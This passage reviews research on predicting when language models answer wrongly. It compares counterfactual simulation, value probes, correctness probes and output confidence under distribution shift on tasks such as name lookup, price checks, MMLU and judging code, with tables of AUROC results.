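The version that Huang and colleagues call "output mapping" counts the base runs that give the expected answer, which requires a rule for extracting the answer from the text. Their other version uses the probabilities of the first n tokens of the expected output in the altered runs, so it needs no such rule.

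To know which answer to expect in the base runs, we have to know which position the test run should contain. The paper allows this to be taken from either the model's output or the test input. A user who doesn't know the right answer would have to rely on the output, because working out the position from the input amounts to solving the task. A short program can easily do that here, but not for most questions people ask a language model. If the scores for the name task relied on the input, they would overstate how well the method works when the right answer is unknown.

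PriceTag has two causal variables, one for the comparison with each bound. If the model outputs "yes", meaning that the price is within the range, both comparisons should be true. Copying either one into a base run where only that comparison was false should therefore change the base run's output from "no" to "yes". If the model outputs "no", copying one of the two comparisons into a run with the output "yes" should change that output to "no".

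The second way, the value probe, avoids the extra runs. It is a linear classifier that takes the hidden state's component in the causal subspace and predicts which value the variable has. Its score is the probability it gives to the likeliest value:

score = max over values v of p(V = v)

The score is 0.97 if the classifier gives "second" a probability of 0.97, and 0.55 if it gives "second" 0.55 and "first" 0.45. Huang and colleagues expected low scores for hidden states that fall between the known values or outside the region those values occupy. When the variable has only two values, a linear classifier can flag only the states in between, because the higher of its two probabilities grows with distance from the boundary. A value probe also gives a high score to a run that clearly contains the wrong value, such as "first" when the right answer is the second name.

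### The five tasks

The experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose hidden states have about 4,000 entries. The table shows the mechanism that Huang and colleagues assumed for each task, where they located the causal feature, and how many dimensions they swapped.

| Task | Accuracy before the shift | Causal feature | Position in the prompt | Layers | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that appears once | 98% | Whether it is the first or second name | Second mention of the repeated name | 9–12 | 256 |
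| PriceTag | 96% | Whether the price passes each bound | Whole-number part of the price | 8–12 | 1 |
| Give the country of a city | 90% | The country | End of the city's name | 13–14 | 1,024 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 65% | Position of the chosen option | Last token | 17 | 4 |
| Feign ignorance of Harry Potter | 97% | Whether to refuse | Last token | 18 | 4 |

The assumed mechanism covers nearly all of the solution for the name task and PriceTag. For MMLU, whose 57 subjects include abstract algebra and international law, it covers only the last step, in which the model selects an option, and not how the model decides which option is right.

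For each task, Huang and colleagues drew three random samples and split each into training, validation and test data. Each test set contains 1,024 outputs, or 512 for Harry Potter, and half of them are wrong. They excluded invalid outputs, such as an answer that isn't a name, and kept only prompts that produced invalid outputs less than 10% of the time. The predictors were therefore not tested on cases where the model misunderstood the task. According to the listing for AIMS's *OOD-Prediction*, a Stanford release of the data, there are 142,805 prompts in all, each labeled by whether the model answered correctly.

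Each task has two shifts. In the name task, one shift replaces American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, and the other retells the sentence as a short story with a question about who receives the object. As described earlier, the PriceTag shifts are a new currency sign and typos, and the exam shifts are new option labels and a misleading fifth option. In the city task, one shift puts the labels "city" and "country" into Japanese, and the other is the version with two examples from Suriname. In the Harry Potter task, the prompt quotes a passage and asks which book it is from. One shift lengthens the passage from at most 64 words to 128, and the other adds an instruction to begin the answer with "Book:".

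### Average results

Huang and colleagues report an AUROC for each task and each shift. This table averages those figures, weighting the five tasks equally in the first column and the ten shifts equally in the second.

| Predictor | In distribution | After a shift | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first n tokens, T = 1 | 0.803 | 0.723 | −0.080 |
| Correctness probe on background variables | 0.735 | 0.684 | −0.051 |
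| Correctness probe at the last prompt token | 0.883 | 0.714 | −0.169 |
| Correctness probe on causal variables | 0.902 | 0.781 | −0.121 |
| Value probe | 0.773 | 0.745 | −0.028 |
| Counterfactual simulation, first n tokens | 0.845 | 0.810 | −0.035 |
| Counterfactual simulation, output mapping | 0.904 | 0.862 | −0.042 |

Counterfactual simulation with output mapping has the highest average in both columns, but its in-distribution lead over the probe on causal variables is negligible. After a shift, its average AUROC is 0.139 higher than confidence's. This matches the paper's claim of a 13.84% improvement over earlier methods, so the percentage refers to AUROC points. The relative gain over confidence is about 19%.

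The ordinary probe at the last prompt token gets worse under distribution shift than any other predictor does. It beats confidence by 0.08 in distribution but scores slightly below it after a shift. Someone who used the original data to choose between the two would have picked the probe, and training it would have gained them nothing after the shift.

The value probe's AUROC drops the least under distribution shift, but only because it is low to begin with. It is below confidence's AUROC in distribution and just above it out of distribution. The probe's weakest task in distribution is naming countries, with an AUROC of 0.603, likely because the variable can take 158 values there, one for each country, while the training data contains only 1,024 correct answers, or about six per country.

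Much of counterfactual simulation's lead over confidence depends on being able to parse the answer. Without output mapping, its average after a shift is 0.810, and its lead falls from 0.139 to 0.087. With the new currency sign in PriceTag, counterfactual simulation scores 0.856 with output mapping and 0.624 without it, while confidence scores 0.631. Parsing does not help confidence. The version that uses only the answer tokens averages 0.717 after a shift, about the same as the version that uses the first n tokens.

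### Location and method

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in where it reads the hidden state and how it uses what it reads. The correctness probe on causal variables lets us separate these two differences, because it is trained like an ordinary probe but reads from the causal location. The table compares this probe with the same kind of probe at the last prompt token.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence (first n tokens, T = 1) | Probe at the last token | Probe on causal variables | Value probe |
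|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 |
| Names: retold as a story | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.805 |
| PriceTag: currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 |
| PriceTag: typos | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.870 |
| Cities: Japanese labels | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 |
| Cities: Suriname | 90% → 72% or 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 |
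| MMLU: new option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| MMLU: fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter: new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 |

On MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal feature is at the last token, so the two probes are practically the same. On the other three tasks, moving the probe from the last token to the causal location improves its AUROC on all six shifts and raises the average from 0.697 to 0.809.

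The original data showed little sign of this advantage. In distribution, both probes had an AUROC of 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.895 on cities. Their scores differed only when the prompts changed, by 0.02 to 0.10. Knowing which location affects the answer gave a reason to prefer one probe when their scores on the original data did not.

Huang and colleagues also measured how well probes at different layers and token positions predict errors. Probes worked at many locations in distribution, but at very few after a distribution shift. Those few locations were the same ones where interventions changed the model's answer.

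Location is only part of the explanation, though. Averaged over all ten shifts, moving the probe to the causal variables adds 0.067 AUROC, and replacing the probe with counterfactual simulation adds another 0.081. The second gain also appears on the four shifts of MMLU and Harry Potter, where location can't explain it. On those shifts, the probe on causal variables averages 0.739 and counterfactual simulation averages 0.802.

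The probe on causal variables still loses 0.121 under shift, more than confidence does. Its results on MMLU and Harry Potter are almost identical to those of the last-token probe, even though the causal subspace for those two tasks has only four dimensions. The probe therefore probably uses the whole hidden state at the causal position, including background information that accompanied right answers in the training data, so it could still learn shortcuts. Counterfactual simulation is less prone to this because it copies only the subspace, and no part of it is fitted to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

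A causal role also isn't enough to make a feature useful for predicting errors. When Huang and colleagues compared many candidate subspaces, those with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relation no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in earlier layers controlled the answer almost perfectly and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For instance, the position of a name wouldn't help predict errors if the model always computed it correctly and only made mistakes in later steps.

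### The rephrased story

The safe conclusion is that the last-token probe stops working when the name task becomes a story. Its score of 0.444 would suggest that it ranks wrong answers above right ones, but the score is within one standard deviation of chance (0.073 across the three samples).

The shift is also unusually hard for the last-token probe because it changes both the last token and its role. The original prompt ends mid-sentence with an opening quotation mark, which the name should follow, whereas the story version ends with "Answer:". The repeated name, where the causal feature is, still appears in the text. The last-token probe also did badly on the version with Chinese names (0.607), which ends with "Answer:" too.

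This suggests a simpler reason why the causal location might do better on names, prices and cities. In all three tasks it is on a word the task requires, whereas the last token depends on the prompt's wording. A probe on the repeated name might have kept working after the wording changed even if that position had no special causal role. The comparison between two locations can't distinguish these explanations. But the change of ending doesn't explain every result, because the city prompts end with the same quotation mark before and after the shift, and the causal location was still better by 0.06 to 0.10.

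A probe on the causal location also did poorly on the story task, scoring 0.665, while a probe on background variables scored 0.749. On this shift, the causal feature was useful only with the methods designed for it. The value probe scored 0.805, and counterfactual simulation scored higher.

### Where counterfactual simulation had little or no lead

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten shifts. It did best on the name task, where it scored 0.999 in distribution and 0.997 with Chinese names, and on the cities task, where it scored 0.939 for the Japanese labels and 0.931 for Suriname. On three of those eight shifts, Huang and colleagues mark at least one non-causal method as within a standard deviation of it. These were the typos in PriceTag, the Japanese labels, and the new wording in the Harry Potter task, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.772 and confidence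 scored 0.739.

One of the two exceptions is the exam with new option labels, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.765 and the ordinary probe scored 0.784. Counterfactual simulation was also slightly behind confidence on the original exam, scoring 0.785 while confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little the assumed mechanism covers. The error can happen before the step that the method checks, as with the misread price in PriceTag, so the method can detect a muddled choice but not a clear choice of the wrong option.

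Counterfactual simulation scored 0.919 on the original prompts and 0.860 with longer passages from Harry Potter. Confidence in the answer tokens had the best result on that shift, 0.931, but a user could not have counted on it because its results varied so much between versions of this task. Choosing the best of several confidence scores after seeing the results makes confidence look more dependable than it is.

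### Costs and limits

Counterfactual simulation needs much more computation than the alternatives. A probe or value probe can run on the prompt alone, before the model answers. Confidence requires the model to produce its answer, which takes one pass through the model for each of the N output tokens. Counterfactual simulation needs about N × K passes for K base runs. For the 98 tokens that Huang and colleagues used in PriceTag, ten base runs would take 980 passes, enough for the model to answer the question ten times. A user may not want to use that much computation to decide whether an answer needs checking.

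The method needs no examples of wrong outputs to learn the subspace or compute the score. This helps when errors are rare, as in PriceTag, where finding 500 of them at an error rate of 4% means checking about 12,500 outputs. Layer selection reduces this advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the highest AUROC, which requires both right and wrong outputs to compute.

A more basic requirement is a mechanism to look for. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on the same tasks and leave the discovery of new mechanisms to future work. They argue that partial knowledge is enough, since many applications share a known format such as multiple choice, and that automated tools may eventually propose mechanisms. On MMLU, where only the format was known, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.788 over the two shifts, compared with 0.739 for both confidence and the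 ordinary probe. This gain is much smaller than the one on the name task. None of the five tasks requires several dependent steps of reasoning, and probes fitted on trivia failed completely on problems of that kind.

DAS can only find a variable that occupies a linear subspace, and the value probe also requires flat boundaries between the variable's values. Both methods would miss a variable stored in a curved or more complex form, and a researcher couldn't tell from a failed search whether the variable was absent or stored differently.

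Huang and colleagues tested all ten shifts on a single model with 8 billion parameters. On the unshifted task of naming countries, counterfactual simulation also worked with the base version of Llama 3 8B (0.892, against 0.867 for the best confidence score) and with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (0.877 against 0.649). They didn't run counterfactual simulation on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 because of the computation required. Confidence alone reached 0.898 on that model, close to the 0.908 that counterfactual simulation achieved on the 8-billion-parameter version, so the advantage of counterfactual simulation might be small on the larger model.

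Finally, the average advantage is probably larger than a user would see, because Huang and colleagues chose shifts that lowered the model's accuracy. Similarly, in the series with seven countries, counterfactual simulation had a large lead only where accuracy fell most. The lead of 0.139 is therefore an estimate for shifts that lower accuracy, not for ordinary variation in how people write prompts.

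## A test on computer code

Huang and colleagues chose tasks with short answers, and earlier research had suggested how a model solves most of them. Campos and colleagues tried the two causal methods on a harder task, in which a model judges whether a program it wrote solves a programming problem. Nobody has a full account of how a model does this. Campos and colleagues assumed only that the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains a yes-or-no assessment of the program, and that this assessment determines the answer.

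### Two questions about one program

The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem. It then read each program together with the problem and judged whether the program was correct, answering yes or no in a single token. gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but Campos and colleagues made it answer at once so that the answer always came at the same position. They ran the benchmark's tests and counted a program as correct if it passed them all.

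One can predict either whether a program passes its tests (program correctness) or whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on the program is right (verdict correctness). The two differ when the model rejects a program that fails its tests, because the program is wrong but the verdict is right. Someone deciding which programs to test needs a prediction of program correctness, while someone using the model as a judge needs a prediction of verdict correctness to know which verdicts to trust.

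Many of the verdicts were wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passing programs that a model accepted and the share of failing programs that it rejected, ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the model and the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%.

Campos and colleagues compared six predictors:

| Predictor | What it reads | What has to be fitted or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the answer | A temperature |
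| EigenScore | Spread of the hidden states of several programs for one problem | Nothing |
| Correctness probe | The whole hidden state | A weight for every entry, and a layer |
| LAT | Position of the hidden state along one direction | The direction and a layer |
| Counterfactual simulation | Answers of 16 other runs after a swap | A six-dimensional causal subspace and a layer |
| Value probe | Six numbers from the same causal subspace | The subspace, a small classifier and a layer |

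For each problem, LAT (linear artificial tomography) takes the difference between the hidden states of a passing and a failing program. It then uses the direction along which these differences vary most. Campos and colleagues used LAT only for program correctness and used EigenScore only for whole problems.

### Verdicts in a new programming language

To test the shift between languages, they used 454 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles, with programs in Python, C++ and Java. They fitted each predictor on one language and tested it on the other two, using problems it hadn't been fitted on. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether a verdict was correct.

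| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the three trained predictors performed similarly when the programming language stayed the same. When it changed, AUROC fell by 0.093 for the correctness probe and by 0.031 for the causal methods. The value probe led the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.021. This comparison favors the non-causal methods, because it uses whichever of them did best on each pair of languages. Counterfactual simulation had the same average AUROC as the value probe, but its lead varied more (plus or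 minus 0.043).

The value probe's lead is real but small. Repeating a run on a different machine changed individual results by up to 0.02. The lead also depends on the programming languages used. With predictors fitted on C++ and tested on Python, the value probe scored 0.731 and the correctness probe 0.636, but with predictors fitted on Java and tested on C++, the correctness probe scored 0.739 and the value probe 0.712.

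Part of the gain in Huang and colleagues' experiments came from reading a different token. That can't explain the gain in Campos and colleagues' experiments, where both probes read the last token of the prompt. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain it either. In 13 of the 18 combinations of language pair and data split, the value probe did better at most of its layers than the correctness probe did at its best layer.

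On gpt-oss, all trained methods lost between 0.067 and 0.116, and no causal method significantly outperformed the best non-causal one. Counterfactual simulation had the highest average, but its results varied widely. For example, it scored 0.670 from C++ to Python, with a standard deviation of 0.168 across the three data splits.

### Random subspaces of the same size

The value probe uses only six numbers, and Srey and colleagues had found that probes with few inputs can transfer better than probes on whole hidden states. Its advantage could therefore come from its small size rather than from which six numbers it uses. To check this, Campos and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe on three random six-dimensional subspaces of the same layer. On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, the learned subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75 and the random ones 0.48 to 0.61, so the learned directions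 do matter on this model.

Once the subspace was known, intervening on it did not improve the predictions. Counterfactual simulation needs 16 extra runs per program, but on Qwen3-Coder it did no better than the value probe, which needs no extra runs. Finding the subspace still takes several hours of GPU time per layer.

The same control gave a different result on gpt-oss. In three of the later layers, the learned subspaces had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.91 to 0.95, so they controlled the verdict almost completely. But value probes on them scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than probes on random subspaces. In two earlier layers, where the IIA was 0.54 to 0.64, probes on the learned subspaces scored 0.56 to 0.68 and probes on random ones scored 0.52 to 0.55. On Qwen3-Coder, subspaces with an IIA of 0.95 did predict errors.

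A subspace can contain the model's verdict without containing information about whether that verdict is correct. If gpt-oss's yes or no is already fixed by the later layers, a mistaken yes may look the same there as a correct one. Users therefore can't choose a layer by its IIA. Campos and colleagues chose layers by how well each one predicted correctness on held-out data, which requires labels.

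### Verdicts on a new benchmark

The second shift was between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that call software libraries. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts.

| Predictor | Fitted and tested on LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Fitted and tested on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
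| Correctness probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| Value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 |

Every predictor trained on LiveCodeBench did slightly worse than guessing when tested on BigCodeBench, while confidence scored 0.552. In the other direction, the causal methods did well, but hardly better than confidence. On gpt-oss, all methods scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

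The way the models judged programs changed between the benchmarks, which probably explains much of this. We can work out how often each kind of verdict was right from the published share of programs that passed, the share that were accepted, and the accuracy of the verdicts. The figures are for the first of the three data splits.

| Model and benchmark | Programs that pass | Programs the model accepts | Acceptances that are right | Rejections that are right |
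|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 55% | 58% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 40% | 72% | 46% | 74% |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 45% | 89% | 27% |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 46% | 43% | 59% | 64% |

On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder's yes verdicts were about as reliable as its no verdicts. On BigCodeBench, it accepted far too many programs, and more than half of its yes verdicts were wrong. A predictor that had learned on LiveCodeBench to score a firm yes as likely to be correct would therefore give high scores to many wrong verdicts on BigCodeBench.

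The correctness probe for gpt-oss may have learned only whether the model is about to answer yes or no. A rule that ignores the hidden states and trusts every yes more than every no has an AUROC of about 0.81 on LiveCodeBench, close to the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench the rule has an AUROC of about 0.47, and the probe fitted on LiveCodeBench scored 0.478 there. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model gives its verdict, so it could easily have learned this rule. The rule also averages about 0.70 over the three programming languages, as good as the best trained method in a new language.

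This rule isn't among the six predictors, and matching scores don't prove that the probe used it. But it would be a sensible baseline for any study of verdicts, because without it a high AUROC may only mean that a model's acceptances and rejections differ in reliability. The value probe can't apply the rule as directly, because its score for a verdict is how far its estimate is from 50%, in either direction.

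### Program correctness

When Campos and colleagues used the same judging runs to predict whether the program itself was right, the causal methods lost their advantage. The table gives the average AUROC for the three languages.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
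| Correctness probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

In a new language, LAT and both causal methods still beat confidence by about 0.05 on Qwen3-Coder, but neither causal method beat the best non-causal method for each language pair. On gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than confidence, and the value probe was significantly worse than the best non-causal method. This isn't very surprising, because the causal subspace was chosen for its control over the verdict, and the verdict is often wrong about the program.

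Predictors of program correctness transferred between benchmarks much better than predictors of verdict correctness. On Qwen3-Coder, program correctness predictors fitted on LiveCodeBench scored 0.580 to 0.656 on BigCodeBench, while those fitted on BigCodeBench itself scored 0.590 to 0.688. Even so, the labels from the other benchmark were almost useless, because no predictor trained on them beat confidence by more than 0.006 in either direction on either model.

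### Why confidence is stable, and when it is any good

Confidence changed by no more than 0.005 under language shift, for both targets and both models. Such a small change is almost an arithmetic certainty. Only the temperature is fitted, so a Java program gets nearly the same score whichever language was used to fit it. Both averages also cover the same three languages.

A small loss of this kind is therefore weak evidence that confidence works equally well everywhere. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.61 on Python and 0.69 on Java, and 0.67 on LiveCodeBench and 0.55 on BigCodeBench. Confidence has no fitted direction that could fail when the inputs change, but the model's probabilities may be more informative on some inputs than on others.

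Their usefulness also depends on the target. The score is the probability of "yes" when the target is whether the program is correct, and the probability of whichever answer the model gave when the target is whether the model's verdict is correct. The following invented example shows how the same model can do well on the first target and badly on the second.

| Program | Probability of yes | Verdict | Probability of the verdict | Verdict correct? |
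|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its tests | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |
| Passes its tests | 0.20 | No | 0.80 | No |
| Fails its tests | 0.10 | No | 0.90 | Yes |

The probability of yes is higher for both passing programs than for the failing one, so its AUROC for program correctness is 1.0. The one wrong verdict falls between the two right ones, so the AUROC for verdict correctness is 0.5. The model ranks the programs perfectly, but its threshold for answering yes is too high. gpt-oss seems to have had this problem on LiveCodeBench, where it rejected about half of the correct programs. The AUROC of its confidence there was 0.723 for program correctness and 0.569 for verdict correctness.

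The judge's probability of yes also usually beat a transferred probe on mathematics problems. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three models solve problems from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set, and judge their own solutions. They fitted a probe on attention heads at the point of the verdict. When they fitted the probe on one set and tested it on the other, it lost 0.040 to 0.270 AUROC, and the probability of yes beat it in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the length limit on their solutions also differed between the sets, so the loss may not be due to the problems alone.

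Gulati and Wunder also tried a classifier that used seven surface features of a solution, such as its length and the number of digits. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.030, less than the probe's in every case, but it was worse than the probability of yes in four of the six cases. Comparing predictors by how much their AUROC fell would have favoured the surface features, so it is better to compare their AUROCs on the new data.

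### Hard problems and bad programs

The AUROCs above pool attempts at all problems, so a predictor can score well by recognising which problems are hard, as Bulut showed for mathematical reasoning. Within-problem AUROC compares only attempts at the same problem.

For program correctness in a new language, pooled AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across all methods and both models, but within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64. On Qwen3-Coder, confidence had the highest within-problem AUROC, at 0.629. The predictors therefore mostly detected which problems the model tends to fail.

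Pooled AUROC can't reveal this weakness because few of its comparisons are between programs for the same problem. One LiveCodeBench test set contained 1,646 programs by Qwen3-Coder for 208 problems. Fewer than 1% of the pairs that AUROC compares can come from the same problem, so ranking those pairs perfectly instead of at random would raise pooled AUROC by less than 0.01.

The causal methods lead on verdicts for the same reason. In a new language, the trained predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts had nearly identical within-problem AUROCs, from 0.616 to 0.618. The value probe was ahead because it better recognised problems on which the model judges badly. Within a problem, it was no better than the correctness probe at identifying the programs the model had misjudged.

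Campos and colleagues also fitted probes on hidden states from while the model was writing the program. All the probes in the table predict whether a program is correct, and they all used the same programs.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
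| End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Judging run | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

These results are for the same language. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well as one given the program. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) likewise reports that a probe on the prompt can predict whether the first attempt will pass. Prompt length alone also predicted this better than chance, but the probe still worked after the researchers removed the effect of length.

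On gpt-oss, reading the program did help, and the probes could tell good attempts from bad ones fairly well. But when the language changed, the within-problem AUROC fell to 0.623 at the end of the program and 0.609 in the judging run.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction in a model's hidden states could identify the one correct program among four. With Mistral-7B on BigCodeBench, the best direction picked the correct program 73.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A direction built in the same way from another benchmark, MBPP+, picked it 36.3% of the time, and one built from tasks written by a language model picked it 24.6% of the time.

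Differences in style may explain some of the success on the original benchmark. To build the direction, Ribeiro and colleagues paired the benchmark's own solution with a failing attempt by a language model, so the two programs could differ in much more than the bug. They therefore also made pairs by inserting small bugs into correct solutions. On BigCodeBench, directions built from these pairs detected new bugs of the same kind very well but did not help rank ordinary attempts at a task. Style is less of a problem in Campos and colleagues' data, because the same model wrote both the passing and the failing programs.

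### Agreement among programs

If a predictor mostly recognises hard problems, one could try to measure difficulty directly by checking whether a model solves a problem the same way each time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced EigenScore for this purpose. It compares the hidden states of K answers:

EigenScore = (1/K) × log det(Σ + αI)

Each entry of the K × K matrix Σ measures the similarity between the centred hidden states of two answers. I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. For two answers whose centred hidden states have length 1, the score is about −3.1 if the states are identical and about 0 if they are perpendicular. Because a high score means the answers disagree, Campos and colleagues reversed its sign and used the result to predict whether at least half of a model's programs for a problem would pass.

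EigenScore was close to chance for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench (0.504) and for gpt-oss on BigCodeBench (0.518). It did better for Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench (0.658) and for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench (0.660). Confidence, averaged over the same programs, was never significantly worse than EigenScore, and it scored 0.877 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench.

EigenScore may suit short factual answers better than programs, because two correct programs for the same task can look very different. Campos and colleagues also departed from the original set-up by sampling answers at a temperature of 1 and reading the last layer, whereas Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a middle layer.

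### Choosing what to check

Campos and colleagues recommend starting with the model's confidence, which needs no labelled programs, when deciding which programs to test in a new language. Trained predictors help somewhat on Qwen3-Coder but not reliably on gpt-oss. In a trial with 498 programs, letting gpt-oss reason before judging raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.68 to 0.73 and typically used 1,100 extra tokens per program.

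None of the methods gives dependable verdicts on a new kind of task. A user would first have to test some of the new programs, if only to learn whether the model accepts too many or too few.

AUROC is also a rough guide for someone who can check only a few outputs, because it gives equal weight to all amounts of checking. On GSM8K, Gulati and Wunder found no clear difference in AUROC between a probe (0.858) and the probability of yes (0.873) for Qwen2.5-7B. But a reviewer checking the most suspect 5% of answers would find 40% of the errors with the probe and 31% with the probability of yes. Campos and colleagues report only AUROC, so the value probe's lead of 0.042 could overstate or understate its advantage for a reviewer with little time.

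A predictor that recognises hard problems can help decide how much computation to use on each one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that confidence was better at identifying questions a model tends to get right than at picking out right answers to a single question, where it was near chance on gpt-oss-20b. They used confidence early in a response to decide how many responses to generate, and confidence near the end to weight the votes for the final answer. Compared with always taking a vote among 256 responses, this cut the number of tokens by 82% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

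The distinction matters even more for agents, which work on a task over many steps. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, replayed recorded attempts at software tasks under a fixed token budget. With two million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Favouring tasks with a good estimated chance of success for the tokens they would use solved 162. The estimates initially came from another model's results.

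Stopping an attempt that seems to be failing requires a signal about that particular attempt. In a simulation with one of the models, stopping early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early-warning methods that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The signal became stronger later in an attempt, especially for weaker models, but by then stopping would save much less.

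## Whether causal role is what makes a feature robust

The argument for causal features starts from the fact that much of what a hidden state contains has no effect on the answer. A predictor that relies on such content can fail when the inputs change, because nothing in the model keeps that content correlated with the answer. On this view, a feature that produces the answer can't lose its connection to it in this way, so only such features can reliably predict whether the answer will be correct. That would explain why Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation beat output confidence by 0.139 AUROC after a shift.

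The argument has a gap, because a feature can stay tied to the model's answer without staying tied to whether that answer is right. Campos and colleagues found subspaces that controlled gpt-oss-20b's verdicts but couldn't predict its mistakes.

A feature the model doesn't use can be a better error detector than one it does. Suppose each question has many possible answers and the model always outputs a copy of feature A, which is right 80% of the time. A always matches the output, so comparing the two can't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. Suppose the hidden state also contains feature B, an unused record of the answer that is right 90% of the time, whether or not A is right. If A and B never make the same mistake, B matches 90% of right outputs and no wrong ones. Scoring each output by whether it matches B then gives an AUROC of 0.95.

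Huang and colleagues' methods rely on the assumption that wrong answers come from muddled values of the feature, rather than on comparing A with the output. Showing that a feature is causal doesn't establish that assumption.

### Answers the model holds but doesn't give

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports signals much like feature B. Each prompt lists eight nouns, each paired with an action word ("doctor" might be paired with "paint"), followed by 64 random tokens and a request for the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are random and change with every prompt, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a familiar association, as probes on factual questions often do.

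A linear probe was fitted to read the requested action word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Of 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, 14 made enough mistakes to study. On the prompts these models got wrong, the probe found the right word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed words at random.

The score used to detect errors was the probe's confidence in its reading, made negative whenever the probe and the model disagreed. This score beat the model's output confidence by 0.079 AUROC on average. Without the sign change, the advantage was only 0.003, so nearly all of it came from comparing the probe's reading with the model's output.

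They then froze the probes for six models and changed the prompts. The table gives the lead over output confidence in AUROC.

| Change in the prompts | Average lead | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.018 | 0.206 |
| New nouns and action words | 0.110 | 0.039 | 0.174 |
| New filler text | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.184 |
| New amount of filler | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.134 |
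| New words and new filler text | 0.074 | −0.081 | 0.177 |
| New amount and new filler text | 0.073 | −0.149 | 0.183 |

Averaged over the three single changes, the score's lead over output confidence is 0.100, and it is positive for every model. But output confidence may be too weak a baseline. Before any shift, the score's lead over the entropy of the output probabilities was only 0.025, with an interval that includes zero, and the shift tests don't include entropy. The task is also artificial, with single-token answers.

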